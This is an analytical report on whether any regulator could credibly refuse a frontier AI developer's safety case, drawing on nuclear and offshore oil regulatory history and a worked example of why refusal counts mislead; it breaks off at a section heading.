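# Whether any regulator could credibly reject a frontier AI developer's safety case

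## What does a regulator decide about a safety case, and what counts as a refusal?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety cases entered formal use in the British nuclear industry in 1965, and other hazardous industries adopted them later. Since 2024, researchers, governments and companies have become more interested in safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, built by a handful of developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety policies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body with no regulatory powers, has a research programme on them.

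In older industries, a safety case usually goes to a regulator who can reject it. It is much less clear whether any regulator could reject one from a frontier AI developer. The developer may be a national champion, a company whose success the state treats as a national interest. The state may also depend on access to the developer's models, and opponents of a refusal can always argue that it would give a rival the lead. A regulator can refuse a safety case in several ways, some of which do not appear in the statistics.

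### The argument and its reader

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective (the claim the developer must establish), an argument for it, evidence for each step of the argument, and a scope (the conditions under which the case holds). The paper sketches a case for an AI model that anyone with a free account can use. The claim is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to do so. Experts have drawn "red lines", levels of dangerous capability below which a model could not do serious harm, and this model crosses none of them. The evidence consists of the developer's test results, reports from outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults), a record of how the experts chose the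 red lines, and a forecast of how far users could improve the model after release. The scope includes a condition that the case expires, and the developer must write a new one, once improvements have used up the margin it allowed for them. Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

Unlike a folder of test results, a safety case includes an argument that connects the evidence to a safety claim. Feakins and colleagues criticize one published AI framework for placing evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, without explaining how the evidence supports it. A reviewer could believe every test result in such a document and still not know whether the claim follows. Feakins and colleagues also think that AI safety cases start too late. Engineers in other industries develop the case alongside the design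 and update it until they retire the system, whereas most of the AI proposals have the developer justify a finished model shortly before release. A regulator who first sees the argument when the product is ready has few easy ways left to object.

The developer writes the safety case, someone else inside or outside the company reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it. A regulator often both reviews the case and makes the decision. Readers of the case are supposed to assume the system is unsafe unless the argument convinces them otherwise. So a regulator has to decide whether the developer has shown what it was obliged to show, and can refuse a system without proving that it is dangerous.

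Britain's offshore oil and gas regime, which grew out of the Piper Alpha disaster, puts this into law. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, an operator's case must demonstrate that the company has an adequate management system, has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, and has assessed the risks and taken, or will take, suitable measures to control them. By law, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, reviews the case jointly with a government minister. In practice, according to HSE's *Safety Cases*, HSE and the offshore environmental regulator work in partnership as the Offshore Major Accident Regulator.

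The Offshore Major Accident Regulator's internal step chart, *Framework Diagram* (2021), shows how it assesses a safety case. Specialists each assess their own topic, an assessment manager turns their findings into a recommendation, and a separate official makes the decision. For a new production platform, the decision comes around six months after submission.

Once the regulator accepts a safety case, the operator can start work under the terms the case describes. The operator must follow the procedures it wrote down, get a new acceptance before any material change, and review the whole case at least every five years.

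### Permission and notice

HSE's *Permissioning and licensing* defines a permissioning regime as one in which an activity can start or continue only when the regulator has given its consent, issued a licence or accepted a safety case. Production platforms fall under such a regime, so operating one without an accepted safety case is unlawful.

Well operations fall under a different rule in the same regulations. A company notifies the authority at least 21 days before drilling and may then proceed unless the authority objects. The notification resembles a small safety case, and the authority can stop work on either a platform or a well. The rules differ in what happens when the authority doesn't respond. If its reviewers are short of staff or undecided, the platform stays idle but the drilling starts. A timid regulator can therefore hold up a platform by not signing, but to hold up a well it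 has to object in time and take the blame.

Weaker arrangements are also possible. In one, developers must give the regulator a safety case when they release a model, but the regulator has no formal power to penalise them or restrict the release. Buhl and colleagues, who describe this arrangement, see it as a way for regulators to gain experience before they acquire stronger powers. In another, regulators would examine the safety case only afterwards, to judge whether a developer had been negligent. Both could improve safety, but neither would let a regulator refuse a safety case.

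### The forms a "no" can take

A formal refusal is a final decision not to accept a submission or grant a licence. Offshore, the regulator would give it in the letter that closes the assessment. The 2015 Regulations also let the authority act more directly. If it notifies the operator that the measures in a safety case are insufficient, the operator must not run the installation until the authority changes its opinion.

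Most problems emerge well before that letter. A manager does an initial review of each offshore case in about the first fifteen days, and the Offshore Major Accident Regulator instructs its staff to return any case with "limited prospect of acceptance". The operator can then resubmit or give up. By returning a case, the regulator rejects it as incomplete or too weak to be worth assessing, but does not rule on whether the platform is safe.

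Even after a case passes the initial review, the regulator can send it back during the full assessment. In a send-back, the regulator asks for more evidence or changes and withholds permission in the meantime. Under the Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *Competent Authority Portal ('CAP') Industry User Guidance for Safety Cases* (2025), operators should expect formal "assessment issues" wherever information is missing, inadequate or wrong and the problem may be relevant to a major accident. The operator answers each issue separately. If the inspector finds an answer unsatisfactory, the issue goes back to the operator, and the decision date may slip. The regulator has not refused the case at this stage, but the operator cannot use its platform.

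A regulator can partly refuse a safety case while accepting it, by approving a smaller activity or a shorter period, or by accepting the case on the understanding that the operator will change something. After the decision, offshore operators must upload a final copy of the case that includes any "committed amendments", the changes they promised during the process. How effective these conditions are depends on how willing the regulator is to check them later.

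The applicant can also withdraw. According to the offshore guidance, a withdrawal normally follows a discussion with the inspector, which suggests that at least some withdrawals are refusals that both sides preferred not to put in writing. An outsider usually cannot tell these from withdrawals by companies that ran out of money or changed their plans.

Finally, a regulator can order an operator to stop after accepting its safety case. The offshore authority can direct an operator to revise an accepted case, giving it at least 28 days, and can suspend the case if the revisions are not good enough. The operator must shut the installation down during the suspension. The authority has to explain why it thinks the suspension is necessary. An order to stop is likely to meet more resistance than an initial refusal because it affects a running business with staff and customers.

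### What makes a refusal credible

A regulator with the legal power to refuse a safety case may not use it. A refusal is credible when the regulator has the legal power to issue it, the knowledge to justify it and the will to make it, and when the decision then stands.

A regulator has the legal power to reject a safety case if the law bans the activity until the regulator accepts the case, or at least lets the regulator halt the activity. A body that can only test a system and publish its findings does not have this power.

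A regulator needs enough knowledge to find a flaw in a safety case and explain why it is a flaw. Developers have a large advantage in knowledge, and Buhl and colleagues expect AI expertise to stay concentrated in the companies. They doubt that reporting duties can transfer all of it, since some of what developers know is tacit. Medicines regulators have narrowed a similar gap. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, which examines whether American drug regulation could be a model for frontier AI, point out that the drug regulator sees clinical trials and their results on roughly the same schedule as the firm. The regulator also needs an acceptance criterion, a stated standard that the submission must meet, and frontier AI has no agreed one.

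A regulator's willingness to reject a safety case is hard to observe. Reviewing a case takes judgement, and Buhl and colleagues warn that this leaves room for undue favours to the industry. Willingness can also fail without outside pressure, when one specialist objects and everyone else wants to finish. HSE has a written procedure for what it calls a "finely balanced decision", in which one discipline finds the case unacceptable and all the others would accept it. The people involved write down their views, meet, record the outcome, and move to a further stage if they still disagree. The procedure keeps the dissent on record but does not determine which side should prevail.

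The last condition is that nobody overrides the decision, meaning that no government, legislature, court or higher official reverses or bypasses it. Refusals can still be credible when there is a right of appeal. British law allows appeals against the prohibition notices that safety inspectors issue, and a regulator whose reasons hold up on appeal gains credibility. But if a minister reverses a refusal within a week, every developer learns that the next one can be reversed too.

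A refusal that fails any one of these conditions is not credible, but it can be hard to tell from outside which one failed. Overriding a refusal is easier to defend when the regulator gave weak reasons for it. Officials who expect to be overridden may stop refusing, which looks like a lack of will even though the problem is that a refusal would not have stood.

### Why the number of refusals misleads

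The number of times a regulator has refused a safety case can be a poor guide to whether it is able to refuse one. In a hypothetical example, developers prepare 100 safety cases, 20 of which are deficient, and three reviewers each handle the same 100.

Reviewer A accepts every case. Reviewer B stops 16 of the 20 deficient cases and 4 of the 80 sound ones. Developers fear reviewer C enough to repair all 20 deficient cases before submitting them, so C finds nothing wrong and accepts every case.

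| Reviewer | Cases refused | Cases accepted | Deficient cases among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| B | 20 | 80 | 4 (5%) |
| C | 0 | 100 | 0 (0%) |

A and C have the same refusal count, but A is useless and C has removed every deficient case. A high count is also weak evidence of effective review. A reviewer who refused 20 cases at random would match B's total but catch only 4 of the deficient cases on average. That would leave 16 among the 80 accepted, or 20%, the same rate as A, and would block many sound projects with no benefit.

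Reviewer C is partly realistic. Carpenter and Ezell argue that a firm tests more than it otherwise would when a regulator sets a higher bar than the firm would set for itself, and that most of the cost of such a regime comes from those tests rather than the final decision. A company with more products on the way also has a reason to keep the regulator's good opinion, and both effects occur before it submits anything.

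This has a limit, however, which Carpenter and Ting work out in a formal model in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*. A firm has a product of uncertain quality *x* and knows more about it than the regulator does. The firm can pay for up to two tests, whose results both sides see, and then either submit the product or drop it. If the regulator approves the product, the firm gains *x* and the regulator gains *x* − *k*, where *k* is the regulator's extra caution. Without approval, both get nothing from the product. The regulator therefore approves only if it expects *x* to be at least *k*, a stricter standard than the firm's own.

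In Carpenter and Ting's model, a product of the better type deserves approval after one successful test, and a product of the weaker type only after two. After one success, the regulator can't tell the two types apart from the public record, so approving will let some weak products through and refusing will block some good ones. Carpenter and Ting conclude that a veto deters firms from submitting the worst products but cannot screen out those that fall just short of the standard. Their data on American drug approvals are consistent with the model's predictions about wrongly approved products, although the data are observational. Reviewer C, who gets every deficient case repaired, represents the most that fear of refusal could achieve. A real regulator with C's reputation would still receive some cases that fall just short.

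The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which authorises surveillance by American intelligence agencies, shows how an approval rate can mislead. Critics called it a rubber stamp because it approved more than 99% of applications. Walton (2013), the court's presiding judge at the time, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this figure covered only final applications. The government normally submits a draft a week earlier. Court lawyers ask questions about it, the judge indicates which way he or she is leaning, and the government may then amend the application or decide not to submit a final one. Walton reported that 24.4% of matters between July and September 2013 were substantively changed as a result of the court's inquiries or actions. A later presiding judge, James Boasberg, said the court modified or pared back about one in five requests, according to Law360's *US judge says FISA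 court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies*.

These numbers show that the court did not sign whatever it received, but they should not settle whether its review was exacting. They come from judges defending their own court, and Walton conceded that it can be a judgement call whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone caused it. One would have to read the changes to tell whether a reviewer who amends a quarter of applications and then approves nearly all of them is being exacting or just helping the applicant fix its paperwork.

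Records of send-backs, withdrawals that follow a conversation with the reviewer, and changes that developers make during the review also help to distinguish reviewer A from reviewer C. A produces none of these. C in its pure form doesn't either, because developers make all their repairs before the review, but they must have learned to fear C from something, and its earlier record should show what. Early contacts can also help. Offshore operators must send the authority a design notification early enough to take its comments into account in the design, and comparing the design before and after those comments would reveal influence that a count of refusals would miss.

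Accidents after acceptance are the most direct evidence. Reviewer A accepted 20 deficient cases and Reviewer C accepted none, so A's decisions should eventually lead to more harm. But accident records are poor evidence for the rare catastrophes that frontier AI safety cases are mostly about. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses a limit of one in ten million per year. If 100 models were in use, each with a risk a thousand times higher, together they would cause one such disaster per century on average. Reviewer A could approve all of them and keep a clean record for decades. For risks of this kind, the evidence therefore has to come mainly from the review itself, including what the regulator asked for, what the developer changed, and whether it would have made the change anyway.

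## How often have nuclear regulators refused or sent back a case?

Nuclear regulators have formally refused few reactors. In 1984 a panel of judges inside the American regulator denied an operating licence to the Byron plant in Illinois. The same regulator rejected an application from the start-up Oklo in 2022, and Japan's regulator rejected the Tsuruga 2 reactor in 2024. In 2026 a Japanese utility withdrew two reactors at its Hamaoka plant from review after it admitted manipulating earthquake data. British regulators usually leave an application open and withhold permission until the company corrects it, or grant permission for a few months at a time.

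### What the counts show

Claims about how rare refusals are tend to be unreliable. In 2013 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, turned down a third reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. Utility Dive reported that the only earlier denial had been for a plant in Louisiana. *Environmental racism*, an account of the Louisiana case by the anti-nuclear group WISE, had already described that applicant as the first the NRC had denied a licence. Both accounts overlooked an earlier denial at Byron. The NRC turned down Calvert Cliffs because the French utility EDF owned the applicant, and the judges in the Louisiana case acted on what WISE describes as environmental racism, so neither denial was based on reactor safety.

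Between 2007 and 2009, companies filed eighteen applications with the NRC for combined licences, which cover both building and running a reactor. Eight ended in licences, and the companies withdrew or suspended the other ten, including Calvert Cliffs. Cheap natural gas and weak demand for electricity explain much of this, so it would be wrong to treat the ten as refusals in effect.

In Japan, reactors had to pass a new review under stricter rules introduced after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. According to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026), fifteen had resumed operation by September 2026, and seventeen were at some stage of the review, including the two at Hamaoka. The regulator had formally rejected one. Delay is the most common form of refusal, but it isn't included in the count of rejections. One of the Hamaoka applications had been open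 for more than twelve years when the company withdrew it.

### Two American refusals

Commonwealth Edison had built much of the Byron plant by early 1982, when an NRC team inspected the construction. The team found no serious defects, but it found that the contractors had done a poor job of testing their inspectors and recording their qualifications. An unqualified inspector might have passed bad work, so the inspection records were weak evidence that the plant was sound.

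Commonwealth Edison responded with a re-inspection programme, in which properly certified inspectors rechecked the work that a sample of the original inspectors had passed in their first ninety days. An original inspector counted as competent if the new inspector agreed with at least 95% of his decisions on measurable features, such as dimensions, and at least 90% of his decisions on the appearance of welds, which take more judgement. If he fell short, the company checked his work from the next ninety days, and if he fell short again, it checked all of his remaining work in that area.

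The licensing board, a panel of NRC judges that hears disputed applications, denied the licence in January 1984, before the final results were in. According to an NRC staff filing (1984), the company had won seven of the eight disputed issues but had not met its burden of proof on quality assurance. The board found that it could not rely on the inspectors of two contractors, Hatfield Electric and the piping firm Hunter, because the company had not re-inspected all of their work. It did not find that the plant was badly built or that the company was incapable of running a reliable quality programme.

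The company appealed. The appeal board agreed that the licensing board had been right to withhold a licence while there was legitimate doubt about the construction. But it held that the licensing board should have waited for the re-inspection results, which arrived a month after the denial, and it ordered a further hearing. This account comes from the appeal board's final decision, which Fitzgerald (1985) sent to the NRC's commissioners in *Review of ALAB-793 (In the Matter of Commonwealth Edison Company)*.

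At that hearing, the company showed that every sampled inspector from Hatfield, Hunter and a third firm, Pittsburgh Testing Laboratory, had met the 95% standard. On weld inspections, however, five inspectors had failed the check of their first ninety days' work. One of them, from the Pittsburgh firm, also failed the check of his second ninety days. The company then re-examined the rest of his accessible work and checked all his colleagues who had done accessible weld inspections, and they all passed. Engineers judged that none of the faults found affected safety. On 16 October 1984 the licensing board concluded that the company had corrected the deficiencies and authorised the licence. The appeal board affirmed the decision in December, and the NRC approved full-power operation of the first reactor on 12 February 1985.

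This evidence was open to doubt because the engineers who judged the faults harmless worked for Sargent & Lundy, the plant's own architect-engineer. The plant's opponents also questioned whether a programme designed to test inspectors could support conclusions about the quality of the plant. The licensing board accepted that the data had limited value for that purpose, but it was impressed that so many re-inspections had found no significant fault.

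The denial therefore lasted nine months and in effect sent the case back. Commonwealth Edison had to go through a second hearing and an engineering review of nearly every fault the re-inspection found. The appeal board upheld the decision to withhold the licence, and the company got it only after producing the missing evidence, so the reversal was not a troubling override.

Outsiders played a large part in the refusal. In an NRC hearing transcript, the Rockford League of Women Voters, which opposed the licence, credits its lawyer with proving quality failures that nobody else would have litigated. The League had an interest in saying so, and NRC inspectors had found the certification problem in the first place. But by the second hearing the NRC's staff supported the company, telling the judges that the re-inspection reinforced the staff's favourable view of the construction. The judges who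 refused the licence were separate from the staff, and a citizens' group could oppose the licence in their proceeding.

The NRC's staff themselves refused Oklo's application. In March 2020 the company, then chaired by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, applied to build and run a small reactor called Aurora in Idaho. According to POWER's *NRC Dismisses Application for Oklo Advanced Nuclear Reactor* (2022), it would have produced 1.5 megawatts, a thousandth of the output planned for Calvert Cliffs 3.

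The NRC knew from the start that Oklo's application had gaps. It accepted the application for review in June 2020 under a new two-step procedure, in which Oklo would fill the gaps before the detailed review began (World Nuclear News, *NRC denies Oklo licence application*, 2022). Oklo submitted two sets of reports in July and October 2021, but the NRC found them "not sufficiently complete" for a detailed technical review, RadWaste Monitor reported.

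On 6 January 2022 the NRC denied Oklo's combined license application for its Aurora reactor. In its denial letter, *Oklo Inc* (2022), the NRC relied on a rule that covers failure to supply information. The process had taken almost 22 months and, according to an NRC press release (2022), had included several information requests, audits and public meetings. The denial was "without prejudice", so Oklo could apply again. GAIN, a programme at Idaho National Laboratory, pointed out in *NRC Denies Oklo Combined License Application* (2022) that the NRC made no findings about whether Aurora was safe.

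Oklo could have asked for a hearing on the NRC's 2022 refusal. Instead, it said it was eager to keep working with the NRC, and in September 2022 it filed a plan for a new application. It has since enlarged the design to 75 megawatts. The refusal stood, and Oklo lost nearly two years of work on the original application. In 2025, however, the Department of Energy chose Oklo for a pilot programme in which the department, rather than the NRC, authorises reactors.

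### Two Japanese cases after Fukushima

Japan set up its present regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), in 2012. The NRA issued its first formal rejection twelve years later, when it refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart. The 1,108-megawatt reactor began commercial operation in 1987 (Dalton, 2024, *Blow For Nuclear Programme As Regulator Blocks Tsuruga-2 Restart*) and had been idle since 2011.

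The NRA based its refusal on a rule it announced in June 2013, which bans reactor buildings and other important facilities from standing above an active fault. A fault counts as active if it may have moved in roughly the past 120,000 years. NRA expert panels concluded in May 2013 and again in March 2015 that an active fault lay under Tsuruga 2, according to World Nuclear News' *Tsuruga 2 non-compliant with safety standards, regulator rules* (2024). The owner, Japan Atomic Power Company, disputed this and applied for a restart in November 2015. The NRA then interrupted the review twice because of problems with the company's geological data, including rewritten descriptions of drilling samples.

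On 26 July 2024 the NRA's review team concluded that it could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor. S&P Global (2024) reported that the company wanted to revise its submission and that the NRA summoned the company's president to explain. The NRA still drafted a rejection in late August and, as Argus Media's *Japan's NRA rejects restart for Tsuruga No.2 reactor* reported, opened it to public comment for thirty days. It made the rejection final on 13 November. Kamisawa, who writes for an anti-nuclear group, gives the same sequence in *Denial of Approval to Restart due to Active Fault*.

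Under the NRA's rule, doubt about the fault counted against the company. The rule applied to every reactor in the country and existed before the company filed its application, so the company could dispute the geology but not negotiate the standard. Even so, the rejection came nine years after the application and eleven and a half years after the first panel's finding. The company kept a reactor it could not run. The decision stood, although the company said it would gather more evidence and apply again.

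The Hamaoka case is more worrying, because the regulator had already accepted the key evidence. Chubu Electric applied for a review of reactor 4 in February 2014 and reactor 3 in June 2015. The plant is in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake, so the review depended heavily on the "design basis ground motion", the strongest shaking the plant must withstand. The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026) reports that the NRA broadly approved Chubu's figure in September 2023.

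Chubu had told the NRA that it calculated twenty sets of seismic waves under different conditions and used the one closest to the average as its representative wave. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) explains that employees first chose the wave they wanted, then picked nineteen others that made it look average. Suppose a hundred honest calculations averaged 1,200 units of shaking. An employee could choose a wave of 1,000 units and add nineteen others that also averaged about 1,000. A reviewer who checked the twenty submitted waves would find that the chosen wave was closest to their average. To detect the fraud, the reviewer would have to see the calculations that Chubu left out.

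The NRA learned of the problem from a whistleblower. It began an internal investigation in February 2025, according to Associated Press' *Japan’s nuclear watchdog halts plant’s reactor safety screening over falsified data* (2026). From May, when NRA officials started interviewing the company, Chubu tried to hide the fabrication, partly by overwriting the hand-picked data, as Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Withdraws N-Reactor Restart Screening Applications* reports. Chubu admitted the fabrication to the NRA in mid-December, and the NRA suspended the review. The scandal became public in January 2026. The NRA's chair, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said the review would have to start from scratch, including the parts the NRA had already approved, or might end in outright rejection.

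Chubu instead withdrew both applications on 25 September 2026, and its president and chairman resigned. According to the NRA, no company had previously withdrawn an application because of misconduct. That month, a committee of outside lawyers reported on 225 suspect seismic assessments and found improper practices in at least 208. *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (张, 2026) adds that the committee lacked the documents to judge the other 17. World Nuclear News reports that the falsification had begun by 2012, that staff felt pressured by senior managers over delays to the restart, and that managers had dismissed whistleblowers' warnings in 2019 and 2021.

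This was a very expensive failure for Chubu. The company expects a special loss of about 380 billion yen for the year, according to *Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal* (2026), where it had earlier forecast a net profit of 160 billion. RTTNews' *Chubu Electric Power Turns To H1 Loss, But Revenue Rises* (2026) gives the new forecast as a net loss of 215 billion yen. (The first of these reports has 21.5 billion, which is hard to square with the size of the write-down and looks like a misplaced decimal point.)

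Chubu may also have lost operating years. Japanese law lets a utility add the time its reactor spent under review to the usual sixty-year limit, but excludes shutdowns that are the utility's fault. According to Jiji Press' *中部電、さらなる困難直面＝再稼働計画、完全白紙化*, Hamaoka will probably not qualify for the extension. The two reactors are already 39 and 33 years old.

Chubu Electric still intends to apply again, according to Jiji Press' *浜岡３、４号機の審査申請取り下げ＝データ不正問題、再稼働白紙に*. The Straits Times' *Japan nuclear plant operator Chubu Electric ordered to improve operations* reports that the industry ministry ordered the company on 6 November to improve its operations. By 1 December the NRA's secretariat had rated the fraud at the most serious of four levels, according to the Japanese media reports that 张 cites, and observers expected a penalty by the end of the year.

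Hamaoka shows that a regulator can be able and willing to refuse a case but not know that it has grounds to. The NRA approved the false figure about nine years into its review of the application. It responded firmly once it knew about the fraud, but it found out only because one person reported it.

### Britain's permissions by instalment

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can refuse a site licence in Britain and can order a reactor to stop. It rarely has to do either, because it raises its objections early. Since 2007, ONR and its predecessor have offered a generic design assessment, in which a vendor submits the safety case for a reactor design before any utility has permission to build it. Vendors enter voluntarily and pay for the regulators' time. If the assessment succeeds, ONR issues a design acceptance confirmation. A utility still needs a site licence and further consents before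 it can build, but ordering a reactor without the confirmation would be very risky.

Four designs entered the first round in 2007, and two left the following year, when Atomic Energy of Canada withdrew its ACR-1000 and GE-Hitachi suspended work on its ESBWR. Neither company had received a refusal, and both had reasons to focus on other markets.

The two designs that stayed were EDF and Areva's EPR and Westinghouse's AP1000. In 2009, British inspectors objected that the EPR's everyday control systems and emergency protection systems depended on each other too much, so that one fault might disable both. The French and Finnish regulators joined them in a public statement that November. EDF and Areva changed the architecture and added a backup system that uses no computers, a major safety change that the British regulator obtained without a refusal.

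On 14 December 2011 ONR gave both designs an interim acceptance. The vendors still had to resolve 31 issues with the EPR and 51 with the AP1000 before final acceptance, so this report counts the decision as a send-back, though both vendors could present it as a "yes". EDF and Areva had a site waiting for the EPR at Hinkley Point in Somerset and resolved their issues in a year. Westinghouse had no firm British customer for the AP1000 and paused the work for several years. It received its final acceptance on 30 March 2017, a day after it had filed for bankruptcy protection in the United States, and nobody has built an AP1000 in Britain.

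ONR's share of the responsibility for this delay is debatable. Westinghouse chose to pause, and it would have closed the same issues much sooner if a buyer had been waiting. Still, ONR did not shorten the list to help a struggling vendor, and it gave final acceptance only after Westinghouse had closed all 51 issues.

ONR has also had to decide about a reactor that was already running. Hunterston B, in Scotland, had two gas-cooled reactors from the 1970s. Each core was a stack of graphite bricks with vertical channels for the fuel and control rods. Graphite cracks as it ages, and nobody can replace the bricks. If enough of them cracked, an earthquake might distort the channels and stop the control rods from dropping in to shut the reactor down. EDF, the station's owner, therefore set a limit of 350 cracks in the core in its safety case.

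EDF shut reactor 3 for an inspection on 9 March 2018 and found more cracks than it had predicted. It later estimated the total at about 370, which was over the limit. To restart, it needed ONR's agreement to a new safety case that allowed for more cracking. EDF supported the new case with further inspections, computer models and tests of a scale model of the core on a shaking table. It pushed back its forecast restart date several times while ONR reviewed the material.

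On 27 August 2020, nearly two and a half years after the shutdown, ONR allowed reactor 3 to restart, but only for about six months of generation. The same day, EDF announced that the station would close by January 2022, over a year earlier than planned. ONR later allowed one more limited run, and reactor 3 shut down permanently in November 2021.

Reactor 3 could have generated about 10 terawatt-hours during the outage at an output of around 480 megawatts. At an assumed price of £45 per megawatt-hour, EDF lost roughly £470 million in sales, although some of the shutdown was planned and EDF saved a little on fuel. ONR's record for this reactor contains no refusal, but a long period without permission was followed by permissions so short that EDF had to keep returning with new evidence.

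Critics of the restart argued that ONR had let EDF raise the crack limit once the reactor had passed the old one. That is a fair description, and a limit does not constrain an operator if the regulator always agrees to revise it, so it is reasonable to ask whether ONR was being strict or avoiding a decision. But EDF had to justify the higher limit with new tests, and it bore the burden of delay throughout. ONR could also have ended generation at each renewal by not signing.

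### Japan before Fukushima

Japan's earlier regulators also had legal powers but rarely used them against the utilities. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa. In July 2012 the commission reported that the accident was man-made and attributed it to collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, wrote the safety guidelines.

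The investigators' clearest example concerned a complete loss of electrical power at a plant, which destroyed the reactors at Fukushima. The Nuclear Safety Commission had told the utilities that they did not need to plan for a long loss of power because it was unlikely. It then asked the utilities to write the justification for that decision, whereas a regulator would normally judge a company's justification before deciding. The investigators had to use their legal power to demand documents before they could prove that the regulator had made this request.

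Japan tightened its seismic guidelines in 2006, and the safety agency asked utilities to check existing plants against them. TEPCO put off its final report on Fukushima Daiichi until 2016, and the agency knew the work was late but did not force TEPCO to speed up. According to the investigators, the agency and TEPCO had also known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cut off all power there. The utilities feared that new requirements would interrupt operations and help opponents who were suing to close their plants, and the regulators went along with them.

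These regulators resemble reviewer A in the earlier example, who accepts every case. An outsider in 2010 would have struggled to tell them from strict regulators, because the utilities submitted thick documents, the regulators held meetings about them, and the plants ran without a major release of radiation. The evidence of their leniency was in their correspondence with the companies.

### What the applicants had in common

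| Case | Ground | Time | Outcome | In use when the regulator objected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byron | Doubts about the competence of inspectors | 9 months from denial to authorisation | Licensed after new evidence | No |
| Oklo Aurora | Missing information | Almost 22 months | Denial stood | No |
| Tsuruga 2 | Active fault not ruled out | 9 years | Rejection stood | No, idle since 2011 |
| Hamaoka 3 and 4 | Falsified seismic data | 11 to 12 years | Applicant withdrew | No, idle since 2011 |
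| AP1000 in Britain | 51 unresolved issues | Over 5 years from interim to final acceptance | Accepted, never built | No |
| Hunterston B reactor 3 | More cracks than the safety case allowed | Nearly 2.5 years | Short permissions, then early closure | Already shut for inspection |

In all six cases the company had failed to show something the regulator required. That made the decisions easier to defend, and it also let the companies return with the missing evidence. Commonwealth Edison did so within the year, Westinghouse took more than five years, and the owners of Tsuruga 2 and Hamaoka both plan to try again.

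The state could also manage without each of these reactors. Oklo's would have supplied a trivial amount of power. Tsuruga 2 and Hamaoka had produced nothing for over a decade, so keeping them shut did not reduce the electricity supply. Hunterston's reactor was one of more than a dozen in Britain and was close to retirement. No foreign rival gained a lasting lead, either. When a reactor stays shut, the country burns more gas or imports more power, and it can reverse this later. Canada's NRU reactor was different because hospitals in many countries depended on the medical isotopes it made, and Parliament overrode the regulator to restart it.

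The Japanese decisions are the best evidence that a regulator can act against a government's wishes. The government's energy plan of February 2025 called for more nuclear power, and both cases set that policy back. Yet no minister reversed the rejection of Tsuruga 2 or saved the Hamaoka applications. Part of the reason may be that the government could still pursue its policy without these three reactors while the others restarted.

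Before 2011, a strict nuclear regulator in Japan would have had to confront the whole industry. The country's 54 reactors supplied around 30% of its electricity, and a tougher rule on earthquakes or power loss would have applied to many of them while they were running. An obvious explanation for why the regulators gave in to the industry is that they were part of a ministry that promoted nuclear power. A 2012 reform made the regulator independent, but nearly every reactor was already off when the new authority opened, so it could also say no without cutting off anyone's electricity. The Japanese record therefore can't show whether independence or the shutdown mattered more.

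## How often have offshore regulators refused or sent back a case?

Australia's offshore regulator turns down roughly one safety case in six, although operators can revise and resubmit them. Britain's regulator raised hundreds of objections in the first two years of its safety case regime but didn't formally refuse any of the cases it finished assessing. Norway's auditors criticised their regulator for using its powers too little and too late. The American agency that approved the Deepwater Horizon's well plans rarely obstructed the industry.

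### How Piper Alpha led to the safety case rule

On 6 July 1988, a maintenance crew on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by Occidental Petroleum, removed a safety valve from a pump. Later that day the night shift, who probably didn't know the valve was missing, started the pump. Gas condensate leaked and exploded, and the fire burst pipelines that carried gas from neighbouring platforms. The disaster killed 167 people.

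Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led a 13-month inquiry into the Piper Alpha fire and made 106 recommendations in November 1990 (Vielvoye, 1990). The Department of Energy was then responsible for both developing North Sea oil and policing safety there. Its inspector had visited the platform the month before the fire, and Cullen found the department's inspections too superficial to test how Occidental managed safety. He recommended that each operator set out in a safety case how it controlled its major hazards, and that a body other than the department assess it.

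The government accepted all of Cullen's recommendations, according to Hansard (1996). In April 1991 it moved responsibility for offshore safety to HSE, under the employment minister. Barrell (1992), who ran HSE's new offshore division, describes the change. The safety case regulations took effect on 31 May 1993. Operators had six months to submit a case for every existing installation, and HSE had two more years to assess them. After 30 November 1995, it was illegal to run an installation without an accepted case.

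HSE received all 216 cases for existing installations on time. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* (1994), HSE agreed with the industry on 61 "exemplars" to assess first and planned to judge at least one from each operator so that the companies could learn from the feedback.

The transition put HSE under pressure to accept cases. Nearly all of these installations were already operating, so a refusal that lasted past the deadline would have shut them down. HSE was also behind schedule. It had completed 92 assessments by the end of March 1995, against a planned 118. It had averaged about six a month since the submission deadline, and up to 124 remained for the last eight months, or about fifteen a month. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) explains that HSE used the number of acceptances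 as a principal measure of how well it and the industry were implementing the regime, so a refusal counted as a lack of progress. The industry's trade association later said that HSE had accepted a case for every installation by the deadline.

### How a British assessment works

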